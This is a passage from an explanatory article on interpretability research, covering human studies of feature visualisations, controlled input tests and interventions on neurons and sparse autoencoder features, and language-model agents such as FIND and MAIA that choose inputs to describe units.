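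With natural references, people were right in about 80% of trials for every network. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on Inception-V1. The results showed no sign that units in larger networks are easier to understand, although a larger network could in principle give each concept its own unit.

The exact order of the networks is unreliable, because elimination works better for some than for others. Zimmermann and colleagues found 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract their own control experiment's scores from these figures and conclude that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But a network with a lower baseline has more room above it. The formula for $k$ accounts for this and gives about 57% for both, so the two networks look equally interpretable.

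Zimmermann and colleagues found that natural references were better than optimised ones in all seven networks where they tested both. The other two networks were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches. The researchers left out optimised images for these because the usual optimisation method didn't produce coherent ones.

Poor settings probably don't explain the result, because the researchers adjusted the optimisation separately for each unit and aimed for images that activated it at least as strongly as the best photograph. One batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor, and finding the right settings required several batches. The photographs helped people more and required only a single pass over the dataset.

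Optimised images were much more useful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, misleading changes to pixels, though photographs were still far more helpful. In such a network, the optimiser has fewer ways to raise an activation with meaningless noise. The weakness of optimised images therefore seems to come partly from the network being studied, not only from the method.

#### Weaker activations

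The test photographs so far came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and a similarly moderate point at the low end. With the same reference images, accuracy dropped sharply for natural references and was close to chance for optimised ones.

Photographs are better than optimised images in this comparison, but nine of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly are still a poor basis for describing its whole range. Optimised images have the same serious limitation, as did Paulo and colleagues' descriptions of language-model features.

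Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair, because the weaker photographs might activate the unit for a different reason. They found that activations had a single peak and tailed off smoothly, and took this as a sign that the photographs all activate the unit for the same reason, but I think this is weak evidence.

 Two unrelated triggers whose strengths overlap would also produce a single smooth peak.

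People's more confident answers were more often correct in almost every network when the references were natural photographs, but in two networks at most when they were optimised images. People therefore have little reason to trust their confidence about what an optimised image shows.

### Newer ways of making the images

All of these experiments used versions of one optimisation method, which Olah and colleagues published in 2017, so a better method might change the result. One candidate is MACO, the variant of frequency-space optimisation with fixed wave strengths. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a test of MACO with 191 recruits, using the task with covered photographs. Participants saw four reference images made with the older method, four made with one of two versions of MACO, or none.

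*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the results for 174 of these people. MACO helped them more than the older method did, and the older method was not significantly better than no references. All the units were output units, so the result may not hold for units in the middle of a network. More importantly, nobody saw natural references, so the experiment can't show whether MACO helps as much as photographs do.

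*VITAL* (2025) has the same gap. It presents another method and a study with 58 participants, who rated how well an optimised image fits a given word, rated how well it fits photographs that strongly activate a neuron, and described an image in their own words. VITAL's images did best, leading by more than 0.2 in the median similarity score for the descriptions. But when participants compare an optimised image with photographs, the photographs are the standard, so the optimised image can match them but can't score higher by showing something they obscure.

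Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by elimination. Participants studied an SAE feature from a vision transformer, then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active or wrote a description of the feature. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicks was 86 for a transformer trained to classify images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size. This agrees with the earlier finding that newer models are no easier to interpret.

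These tasks would be a good way to compare optimised and natural images, but the study doesn't do so. Every participant saw together a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. The results also give another reason to be wary of participants' confidence, as they felt surest when describing features of a model called DINOv2, which came last both for clicks and for agreement between people's descriptions.

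The direct comparisons so far come from one group of researchers, who mostly tested channels in convolutional networks. Results could differ for SAE features. Channels often respond to several unrelated things, and nine photographs may show this variety better than nine optimised images. If a feature has only one meaning, photographs would lose that advantage.

### When people can choose the next image

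None of these experiments let participants choose the images. In the study of nine networks, participants learned after each answer whether they were right, but they never saw the same unit twice, so they couldn't use this feedback to test a guess about it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues explain that they simplified the task in the experiment with covered photographs by having participants choose between two given changes instead of deciding for themselves what to change.

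The results are therefore evidence against relying on optimised images to show people what a unit responds to. They provide little evidence about adaptive querying, in which a person who suspects that the branch matters can cover it and measure the unit's response.

In the experiment with covered photographs, the researchers decided where to put the squares by comparing the activations for different positions. A square 90 pixels wide fits into a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in 18,225 positions, although a few dozen would be enough to find the important region roughly. Without using any reference images, the search found the square that reduced the activation most. People who studied nine reference images could tell which of two squares reduced the activation less in only about two thirds of trials, whereas this can be determined exactly with two forward passes, one for each square.

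People still need to interpret these measurements. A good description of a unit should predict its activations on images that nobody has run through the network, but the search gives a result for only one photograph at a time. To turn these results into a description, a person has to notice that the important region contains a bird's head in one photograph after another, and then think of other things that might have the same effect.

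A direct test would give two groups of people the same exemplars and the same number of further images. One group would choose each image after seeing the unit's response to the previous one, while the other would receive images picked in advance. Both would then predict activations on new images, including some with a bird and no branch, or a branch and no bird. If the test used only ordinary photographs, a group that had worked out whether the bird or the branch matters might score no higher than a group that hadn't.

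## Designing controlled tests: changing the input and changing the unit

An experimenter who covers the branch in a photograph, leaves the bird in view and measures the unit's response is running a controlled test, because only one thing has changed. With text, the experimenter can similarly use a description of the unit to predict its response to inputs that differ in known ways, then check those predictions. Interventions, which change the unit instead of the input, can also be controlled tests.

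### From a description to a set of inputs

Suppose a unit's exemplars suggest the description "the word 'court' in legal text". The experimenter first tries a *positive control*, a few new sentences that fit the description perfectly, such as "The judge asked the court to be silent." If the unit stays inactive on these, the description is wrong or far too broad, and finer tests would be pointless. Rerunning some of the original exemplars with the same code helps rule out a mistake in the set-up.

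Some descriptions fail this check. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. Neuronpedia described one SAE feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description gave zero activation. The feature responds to code in Dart, a programming language. An automated description of another feature was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both descriptions name a broad category that contains the real trigger, so they could fit every exemplar and still be useless for writing new ones. The researchers chose these cases to show the strengths of their method, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

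A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in a single property, such as "The court dismissed the appeal" and "The panel dismissed the appeal". If the unit is much more active on the first sentence, the word "court" is probably the reason. But replacing a word can also change the number of tokens or make the sentence less natural, and "panel" might suppress the unit. Testing several replacements makes a wrong conclusion less likely.

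Boundary inputs test where the description stops applying. For the court unit, they could include "The tribunal dismissed the appeal", which keeps the topic but changes the word, and "The tennis court needs a new net", which does the opposite. Inputs that similar units might respond to are also useful. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) points out that many SAE features can have the same description. If a dictionary contains one feature for courts and another for legal institutions in general, sentences about police and parliament help to tell them apart, while sentences about cooking do not.

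The contexts should vary too. A description that covers all legal text ought to hold in headlines, contracts and dialogue, and at the end of a long document as well as the beginning. Word order also matters, because in most language models the activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "The court was empty when the judge arrived", "judge" comes too late to affect the activation at "court".

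### Crossing the word with the topic

To find out how the word and the topic work together, the experimenter can write sentences for all four combinations, which statisticians call a two-by-two *factorial design*. One set might be:

- When the judge arrived, the court was empty.
- When the judge arrived, the room was empty.
- When the coach arrived, the court was empty.
- When the coach arrived, the room was empty.

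Suppose that many such sets give these average activations, which are invented:

| | With "court" | Without "court" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Sports text | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Adding the word raises the activation by 7.0 in legal text but only 1.5 in sports text. The difference between these two increases is the *interaction*:

$$(8.0-1.0)-(2.0-0.5)=5.5.$$

If the effects of the word and the topic simply added together, legal text with "court" would have an activation of 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. The actual value is 8.0, so neither the word nor the topic alone describes what the unit responds to. A single minimal pair would not have revealed this. Comparing 8.0 with 1.0, the value for legal text without "court", suggests that the unit responds to the word, and comparing 8.0 with 2.0, the value for non-legal text with "court", suggests that it responds to the topic.

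"Court" usually has a different meaning in the two kinds of text, so the unit could still be responding to the word whenever the topic is legal, or only when the word means a tribunal. The sentences "The lawyers argued about the cost of the tennis court" and "The striker took his club to court" separate these possibilities. The unit should respond more to "court" in the first sentence if its response depends on a legal topic, and more in the second if it depends on the legal meaning.

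An interaction between activations also doesn't prove that the network combines the two properties in any special way. Suppose an SAE feature's sum starts at −3, "court" adds 5 and a legal topic adds 4. The sums are 6 with both, 2 with only the word, 1 with only the topic and −3 with neither, so the two effects are purely additive. But the activation is zero when the sum is negative, which creates an interaction of (6 − 1) − (2 − 0) = 3. "The word 'court' in legal text" may still be the best short description of the activations, but the sum before negative values are set to zero is a better guide to the mechanism.

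#### Fixing the threshold

A description often predicts only whether a unit will be active, but the measurement is a number, so the experimenter needs a threshold. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes it easy to confirm almost any description. Suppose a test uses legal and sports text, with and without the word "court". With a threshold of 5, only legal text with "court" counts as active, so the unit seems to need both properties. At 1.5, sports text with "court" also counts, so the unit seems to respond to the word. At 0.7, legal text without "court" counts too, so either property seems to be enough.

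The experimenter should therefore choose both the activation threshold, for instance half the activation of a typical exemplar, and the pass mark before running the test. Liu and colleagues require success rates of at least 0.8 on activating prompts and on boundary inputs separately. This is stricter than requiring a combined score of 0.8, which a description could reach with success on every activating prompt but only two thirds of the boundary inputs.

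#### Repeats without noise

An artificial network has no noise, so running the same sentence 20 times normally adds no information. Repeated tests have to use different wording because the relevant variation is between sentences.

For the court unit, the experimenter could write 20 sets of four sentences and calculate the interaction for each set. If the results average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 3.0, the standard error is $3.0/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.67$, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1 to 6.9. This interval applies only to sentences of the same kind. If all 20 sets mention a judge, the unit might respond to "court" only after "judge", and adding more sets from the same template would not reveal this.

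Findings from chosen inputs need testing on fresh examples as much as findings from dataset exemplars do. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes such a test, in a search for SAE features involved in making verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers evaluated 1,449 features on 12 pairs of nouns, each with a subject and a distracting noun, and selected a group of six. They fixed this group before testing it on 32 new pairs that shared no vocabulary with the earlier ones.

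### Looking for counterexamples

Researchers can also use boundary inputs to improve a description. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) observe that automated descriptions tend to be too broad and to overlook that a feature may have several meanings. They test descriptions on sentences that do not activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. They build descriptions from separate components and refine them step by step along the branches of a tree. They report that this produced better descriptions, and that the closely matched inactive sentences exposed biases in existing methods. Separate components seem especially useful for a unit with alternative triggers, since a counterexample to one component need not affect the others.

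*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that are supposed to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these features by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait", "therefore" and "let", so a feature that responds to one of these words would pass the same test.

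The study covered 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. In each, the researchers selected the 100 features with the largest standardised difference between the two kinds of text. This measure, *Cohen's d*, is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

For each feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most strongly in reasoning text and inserted three of them into non-reasoning text. They also inserted short sequences of tokens, and tokens together with the words that often precede them. They classed a feature as token-driven if the insertion raised its activation with an effect size $d$ of at least 0.8 and $p<0.01$, and put features with smaller effects in separate categories. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active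 after the insertions.

For the remaining features the researchers analysed, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample. Non-reasoning texts in a similar style, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine, activated the features. Paraphrases of reasoning that kept its meaning suppressed them. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

The insertion test covers only one row of the two-by-two table. It shows that the tokens matter outside reasoning, but a reasoning context could still strengthen their effect considerably. For the court unit, inserting "court" into sports text raises the activation from 0.5 to 2.0. If activations in both versions have a standard deviation of 1, then $d=1.5$ and the unit counts as token-driven, although the word has nearly five times as much effect in legal text. The paraphrases address the other row, but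 the researchers used them on the features that the insertion test hadn't already explained. The classification also uses the largest effect from several kinds of insertion, so each feature has several chances to count as token-driven. Still, a feature that activates on complaints about coffee machines needs a narrower description than "reasoning".

Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might favour such words. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ moves every feature's activation towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes it if it is smaller than that. A word that appears in most reasoning texts can put all of its strength into one direction, while the reasoning itself can take many forms and spreads over $k-1$ directions. If the spread-out part has a total strength of $b$, the share of its squared length that survives is at most

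$$\frac{2\phi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For example, let both parts have strength 1 and let $\lambda=0.5$. The word keeps an activation of 0.75. With 100 directions, $u=2.5$ and no more than 1.4% of the other part's squared length survives. The researchers treat this as motivation for their tests, not as a model of how SAEs actually train, and the experiments would be just as informative without it.

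### Testing descriptions that had high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Another group had used GPT-4 to describe 300,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

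For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of these phrases. To find activity that the descriptions missed, the researchers searched a large corpus for phrases that activated each neuron. GPT-3.5 judged that 50% of these phrases fitted the neuron's description. The harmonic mean of the two rates was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons.

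One neuron's description was "days of the week". The neuron was active on a sentence about Wednesday, inactive on one about Thursday, and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The researchers counted any activation above zero as active, so a faint response to Philadelphia would count against the description as much as a strong one. With a higher threshold, the descriptions might have covered more of the neurons' activity, but the neurons would also have counted as inactive on more of the phrases that fitted their descriptions.

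The descriptions had done well in the earlier test because it used only ten texts per neuron, the five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If 1 text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is only 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. If phrases were written from the description instead, about half of them would contain "2001". In this case, a few chosen inputs would reveal an error that might take thousands of random texts to find.

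Among the 300 neurons, the earlier scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with the new results. This is weaker evidence against the earlier scores than it seems, because they all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect across such a narrow range.

### Changing the unit

Three kinds of intervention are common. *Ablation* removes the unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. *Amplification*, also known as steering, holds the activation at a high value. In a *swap*, the experimenter runs the model on another input, records the unit's activation, and inserts that value while running the model on the original input.

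For a neuron, this simply means overwriting one number. An SAE feature isn't part of the model, so the experimenter has to edit the layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$. Changing feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ gives

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(f_i'-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast this with replacing $\mathbf{x}$ by the SAE's reconstruction and editing that. Because a reconstruction is never perfect, this also deletes everything the SAE failed to capture, and any change in the output could come from that loss instead of the feature. The formula above avoids this problem by keeping what the SAE missed.

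These interventions test how the unit affects the output, but they don't show what activates it. Ablation tests whether the output on a particular input depends on the unit. Amplification tests whether the unit can push the output in some direction, and a swap tests whether its activation carries information that distinguishes two inputs.

Ablation also needs enough inputs to establish a reliable effect, but an experimenter who keeps adding inputs until the result looks convincing will find too many false effects. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes a test that the experimenter can stop at any time. It compares runs with and without a feature and builds up a number from the comparisons. If the feature has no effect, this number has an expected value of at most 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however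 often the experimenter checks it. The method also limits the share of false discoveries when a researcher tests many features.

#### Swapping values between inputs

Huang and colleagues used swaps for the other half of their study. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron supplies the year, replacing its activation with the one from a sentence about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. The researchers built similar tasks on unit conversion, number comparison, verb tense and capital cities, which covered the concepts in 80,000 of the descriptions.

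Researchers swapped groups of neurons chosen at random, by their GPT-4 descriptions, or by their measured activations. On most tasks, neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept had no more effect than random ones, though neurons described as responding to numbers had somewhat more. Neurons whose activations distinguished the relevant words from others had much larger effects. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons chosen this way produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

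This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about what activates a neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every year and zero on everything else. "Years" would be a perfect description of it, yet swapping its activation between 2000 and 2023 would do nothing, because the two values are the same. A swap can only reveal information that the activation carries, and this neuron's activation distinguishes years from other words but not one year from another.

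### Descriptions built from output effects

The effect on the output can itself supply a description. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare the usual method, which uses a unit's strongest exemplars, with two others. *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

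$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i).$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $\mathbf{w}$ contains one number per token in the vocabulary. A language model writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest. *TokenChange* instead intervenes by amplifying the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

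The study covers about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four language models and tests each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones. The description passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while its model continues several prompts, then repeat this with two random units. Another language model picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

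Amplifying a feature too little has no visible effect, amplifying it too much produces nonsense, and the same activation can be too little for one feature and too much for another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore adjust the strength until the model's next-token probabilities have moved by a fixed amount, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* compares interventions at equal divergence, at equal settings, and at the setting that turned out best for each, and finds that their relative performance depends on which of these the researcher uses.

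Descriptions from exemplars did better on the input test, and descriptions from output effects did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined the sources did best overall. For features from one set of SAEs, descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange together scored within 3.5 points of the exemplar descriptions even on the input test.

That gap is small partly because the test is easy. If the sentences were spread evenly over the four combinations in the court table, those with "court" would have an average activation of 5.0, compared with 0.75 for those without it. Legal sentences would average 4.5 and sports sentences 1.25. Both "the word 'court'" and "legal text" would pass, although neither is right. The test can detect a description that has nothing to do with the unit, but it rarely distinguishes a rough description from a precise one.

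The researchers also compared descriptions of 100 features by hand, considering only descriptions that passed both tests. The two kinds were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output description was more general, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature is active on sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war, so it seems to contribute to expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation. (Liu and colleagues found a much larger share of features with different input and output meanings, but in a different sample and with different rules.)

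#### Finding inputs from outputs

A feature's output effects can also help find an input that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning they had never activated on its dataset. For each feature, they produced 150 sentences from the output descriptions and 1,450 random combinations of the tokens that the feature most promoted or suppressed. Among features from the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, 62% activated on at least one of these inputs, compared with 9.1% of features from inside the layers.

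About 73% of the revived features responded to a two-token prompt containing a start-of-text marker and one suggested token. Written sentences activated only 12%. The success therefore came mostly from trying many individual tokens rather than from understanding the descriptions. Some of those features might also have responded to a random token in the same unusual position. Still, VocabProj can suggest tokens with one matrix multiplication, even for a feature that has never been active. Trying these tokens first adds very little work for an experimenter who would otherwise have to search the whole vocabulary.

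### When an edit works by an unusual route

It is natural to think that if changing a unit changes the answer in the expected way, the model normally uses that unit to produce the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can be false. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden activations and returns $x$ unchanged:

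$$\mathbf{h}=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always zero, although it is connected to the output.

We can now treat the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ as a unit and swap in its value from another input. If the original input is 3 and the other is 7, the hidden activations start as (3, 0, 3). The swap adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, which gives (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, just as it would be if the direction normally carried the number, but this happens because variation in the disconnected $h_1$ has switched on the dormant $h_2$, which the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

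Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They swapped activations between sentences that had the two names in opposite orders, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and anything higher reverses it. They used an optimiser to find the most effective direction in a layer of 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream.

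| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 127.5% |

Swapping the whole neuron layer slightly strengthened the correct preference, so the large opposite effect of swapping one direction within it is suspicious. The most informative control removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. This should make little difference if the model really used the direction. Most of the effect disappeared in the neuron layer, but nearly all of it remained in the residual stream. The same control works in the small network, where a swap along $h_2$ alone does nothing because $h_2$ is zero for both inputs.

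One objection is that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on how we choose the axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden activations of the small network makes the misleading direction look like the real one. In a language model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the objection is weaker there. A more practical limitation is that their direction came from an optimiser that searched for the largest effect. A neuron or feature that the researcher selected in advance may be less likely to mislead in this way, but its direction can also contain both dormant and disconnected parts.

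Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several other controls. A null edit runs the whole procedure without changing the unit's value, to check that the procedure doesn't change the output. An edit of the same size in a different direction shows whether any disturbance that large would have had the same effect. Measuring other outputs, such as the model's fluency or its answers on unrelated tasks, reveals damage that the main measurement would miss.

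They also recommend replacement values that occur naturally. Amplifying a unit to ten times its highest observed activation can show how the later layers respond to an extreme value, but they may respond differently to a normal one. A natural value may still produce an unnatural combination of values. In the small network, the swapped value came from a real input, but no real input produces (5, 2, 3).

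Experiments that change the input have the same weakness. Inserting "wait" and "therefore" into a weather report produces text that may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the disruption alone could activate a unit. A simple control is to insert unrelated words at the same places. It is better to write a sentence in which the words fit naturally, although this changes more of the text at once.

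### When ablation finds nothing

Ablation can also miss a real effect, because another unit may be able to do the same job. The solution is again a two-by-two design, this time with two units in place of two properties of the text. These invented figures show how often a model answers correctly:

| | Unit B intact | Unit B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A intact | 90% | 88% |
| Unit A ablated | 89% | 20% |

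Ablating either unit alone lowers performance by one or two percentage points, which most researchers would dismiss. But once unit B is ablated, ablating unit A lowers performance by another 68 points. The same problem arises when changing the input. If a unit responds to either chess or the Sicilian Defence, it stays active when only one of them is removed from a text about both. Such redundancy may be one reason Huang and colleagues saw effects from large groups of neurons but not from single ones.

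Testing every pair is rarely practical. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, and each pair needs runs on many inputs. An experimenter can reduce the number by considering only features that are active on the same token. If 60 features are active, 1,770 pairs remain. But this shortcut would miss a backup unit that is normally inactive and becomes active only after the ablation, which researchers have observed in language models. To find one, the experimenter has to record the other units' activations again after removing the first unit and look for increases.

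## Letting a language-model agent choose the inputs

Writing minimal pairs, crossing properties and looking for counterexamples is slow work for a person, especially with thousands of features to describe. Researchers have therefore started to give the work to an *agent*, a language model that can run programs and read the results before it writes its next step. Most of these agents follow roughly the same loop:

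1. Propose one or more descriptions of the unit.
2. Write inputs that should activate the unit if a description is correct, and preferably some that should not.
3. Run the inputs through the network and read the activations.
4. Keep, revise or drop each description.
5. Stop when a description has passed enough tests, or when the rounds run out.

A language-model agent queries the unit adaptively, proposing inputs based on what it learned in training and on the results so far. No part of the loop calculates expected information gain. Some agents start with exemplars from a dataset, while others have to find their first activating input themselves, which is the harder part of the task.

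### Guessing a hidden concept

Grading an agent on real units is hard because nobody knows for certain what they respond to. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) therefore uses more than 2,000 constructed functions whose behavior is known. Its 200 *entity functions* are the most similar to units. Of these, 140 respond to words related to one concept, such as chess or Greek mythology, and 60 to words related to either of two concepts.

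To compute its output for a word, an entity function asks a language model called Vicuna-13B whether the word is related to the concept. If $p_1$ is the probability that Vicuna answers "1" (related) and $p_0$ the probability that it answers "0", the output is

$$s=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}.$$

The known answers are only approximately right. Words that people listed as related to a concept gave an average output of 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words from other concepts' lists. For hiking, the related words averaged only 0.38.

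In one run, GPT-4 had to identify a function for road transport without any examples to start from. It tried 25 words in four rounds:

| Round | High output | In between | Close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car (0.98) | | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | | bicycle (0.41) | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus (0.98) | train (0.13) | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
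| 4 | motorcycle (0.95) | scooter (0.54) | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

The first round happened to include "car". Without it, GPT-4 would have had five outputs close to zero and no basis for choosing its next words. It chose its later words sensibly, and testing "airplane" and "boat" ruled out transport in general. It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

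This doesn't quite fit the data, because a train is a ground vehicle and scored only 0.13. That low score was the best evidence that roads matter. GPT-4 also never tried a road-related word that doesn't name a vehicle, such as "motorway", so its tests couldn't distinguish road transport in general from road vehicles.

### What the supplied examples were worth

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of using a language model to describe a function. In the first, the agent chose all its own inputs. In the second, the language model received the function's outputs for ten supplied inputs and wrote a description straight away. In the third, it started with those ten and could then run more tests.

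They did this for the entity functions and for 75 *relation functions*, which apply a rule such as giving the capital of a country. A description's score was how often another language model, after reading it, picked the matching example out of three, so guessing would score 0.33.

| Functions | Model | Own queries | Supplied examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
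| Entities | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Relations | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Relations | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The supplied examples came from lists that people had written for each function, and always included two related inputs and eight unrelated ones. They were not a random sample, so the first row does not show that dataset sampling works better. If 1 word in 100 is related to a concept, ten random words have only a 0.4% chance of including two that are. Finding two takes about 200 words on average, a search that the supplied examples made unnecessary.

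The comparison shows how much worse GPT-4 did when it had to do that search itself. Its runs averaged 4.1 exchanges with a function, and language models tended to begin with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no clue when the concept is arachnids or the *New York Times*. GPT-4 is several generations old. A current model would probably guess more of the concepts, but it would still get no useful feedback until it tried a related word.

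Relations are easier to find. Eight of the 25 basic relations take a country as input, so an agent that tries "France" early on gets a meaningful answer. Here GPT-4's own queries did slightly better than the supplied examples, and using both did clearly better than either alone. Once the agent had some informative inputs, choosing more helped it work out the rule.

Further queries did not raise GPT-4's score on entities. This may be partly because the wrong options in the scoring came from other functions chosen at random. Even a description as general as "ground transportation vehicles" is enough to pick "bus" from a list that also contains a Greek goddess and a ski resort.

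The agents were much worse at finding exceptions. Fifty of the relation functions return "undefined" for some inputs, such as every country in South America. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the agents almost always missed the exception, probably because they ran too few tests. It would take about 40 randomly chosen countries to have a 95% chance of including a South American one. A fixed list with one country from each continent would find this exception in six tests, so the agents had difficulty here because they didn't spread their inputs out, not because they lacked adaptivity.

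### Agents that generate images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system for studying image networks built from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. MAIA writes short Python programs that call tools. One tool returns the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. Another makes an image from a written prompt, and a third edits an image according to instructions such as "replace the dog with a lion". For every picture, MAIA receives the unit's activation and a map of where the activation was strongest.

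In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a picture of a horse. The edited picture directly tests whether a unit responds to the horns or to the antelope, and an ordinary dataset is unlikely to contain one like it.

Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector so that they could compare descriptions with known answers. Some of these neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. MILAN is an older captioning system that describes a fixed set of exemplars.

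Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe about a quarter of the neurons. The judges preferred the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of comparisons, and preferred MAIA's to the researchers' in 53%. With ten judges and about 21 neurons, the 53% figure is uncertain by roughly seven points either way, so it doesn't show that MAIA's descriptions were better or worse than the researchers'.

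On real neurons, the benefit depended on the layer. Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 use each description of a neuron to write prompts for images that should activate it, then measured the activations. In the last group of layers of ResNet-152, an image classifier, the average activation was 5.41 for MILAN's descriptions, 7.10 for MAIA's and 7.89 for the researchers' own. In the four earlier groups, MAIA and MILAN were within 0.05 of each other. Units in early layers often respond to edges and textures, which are hard to describe in words or request from an image generator, so better experiments may not have helped much there.

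None of this isolates the effect of choosing inputs, because GPT-4V is also much better than MILAN at writing descriptions. A better comparison keeps GPT-4V and changes its tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues did this for the neurons that the researchers had also labelled, about 25 per network. The table shows how much more strongly the neurons responded to images that should activate them than to neutral ones.

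| Network | ImageNet exemplars | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

DALL-E 3 is a better image generator than Stable Diffusion. In all three networks, the agents that could generate images produced more predictive descriptions than the agent limited to exemplars. The difference was very large for CLIP and small for DINO.

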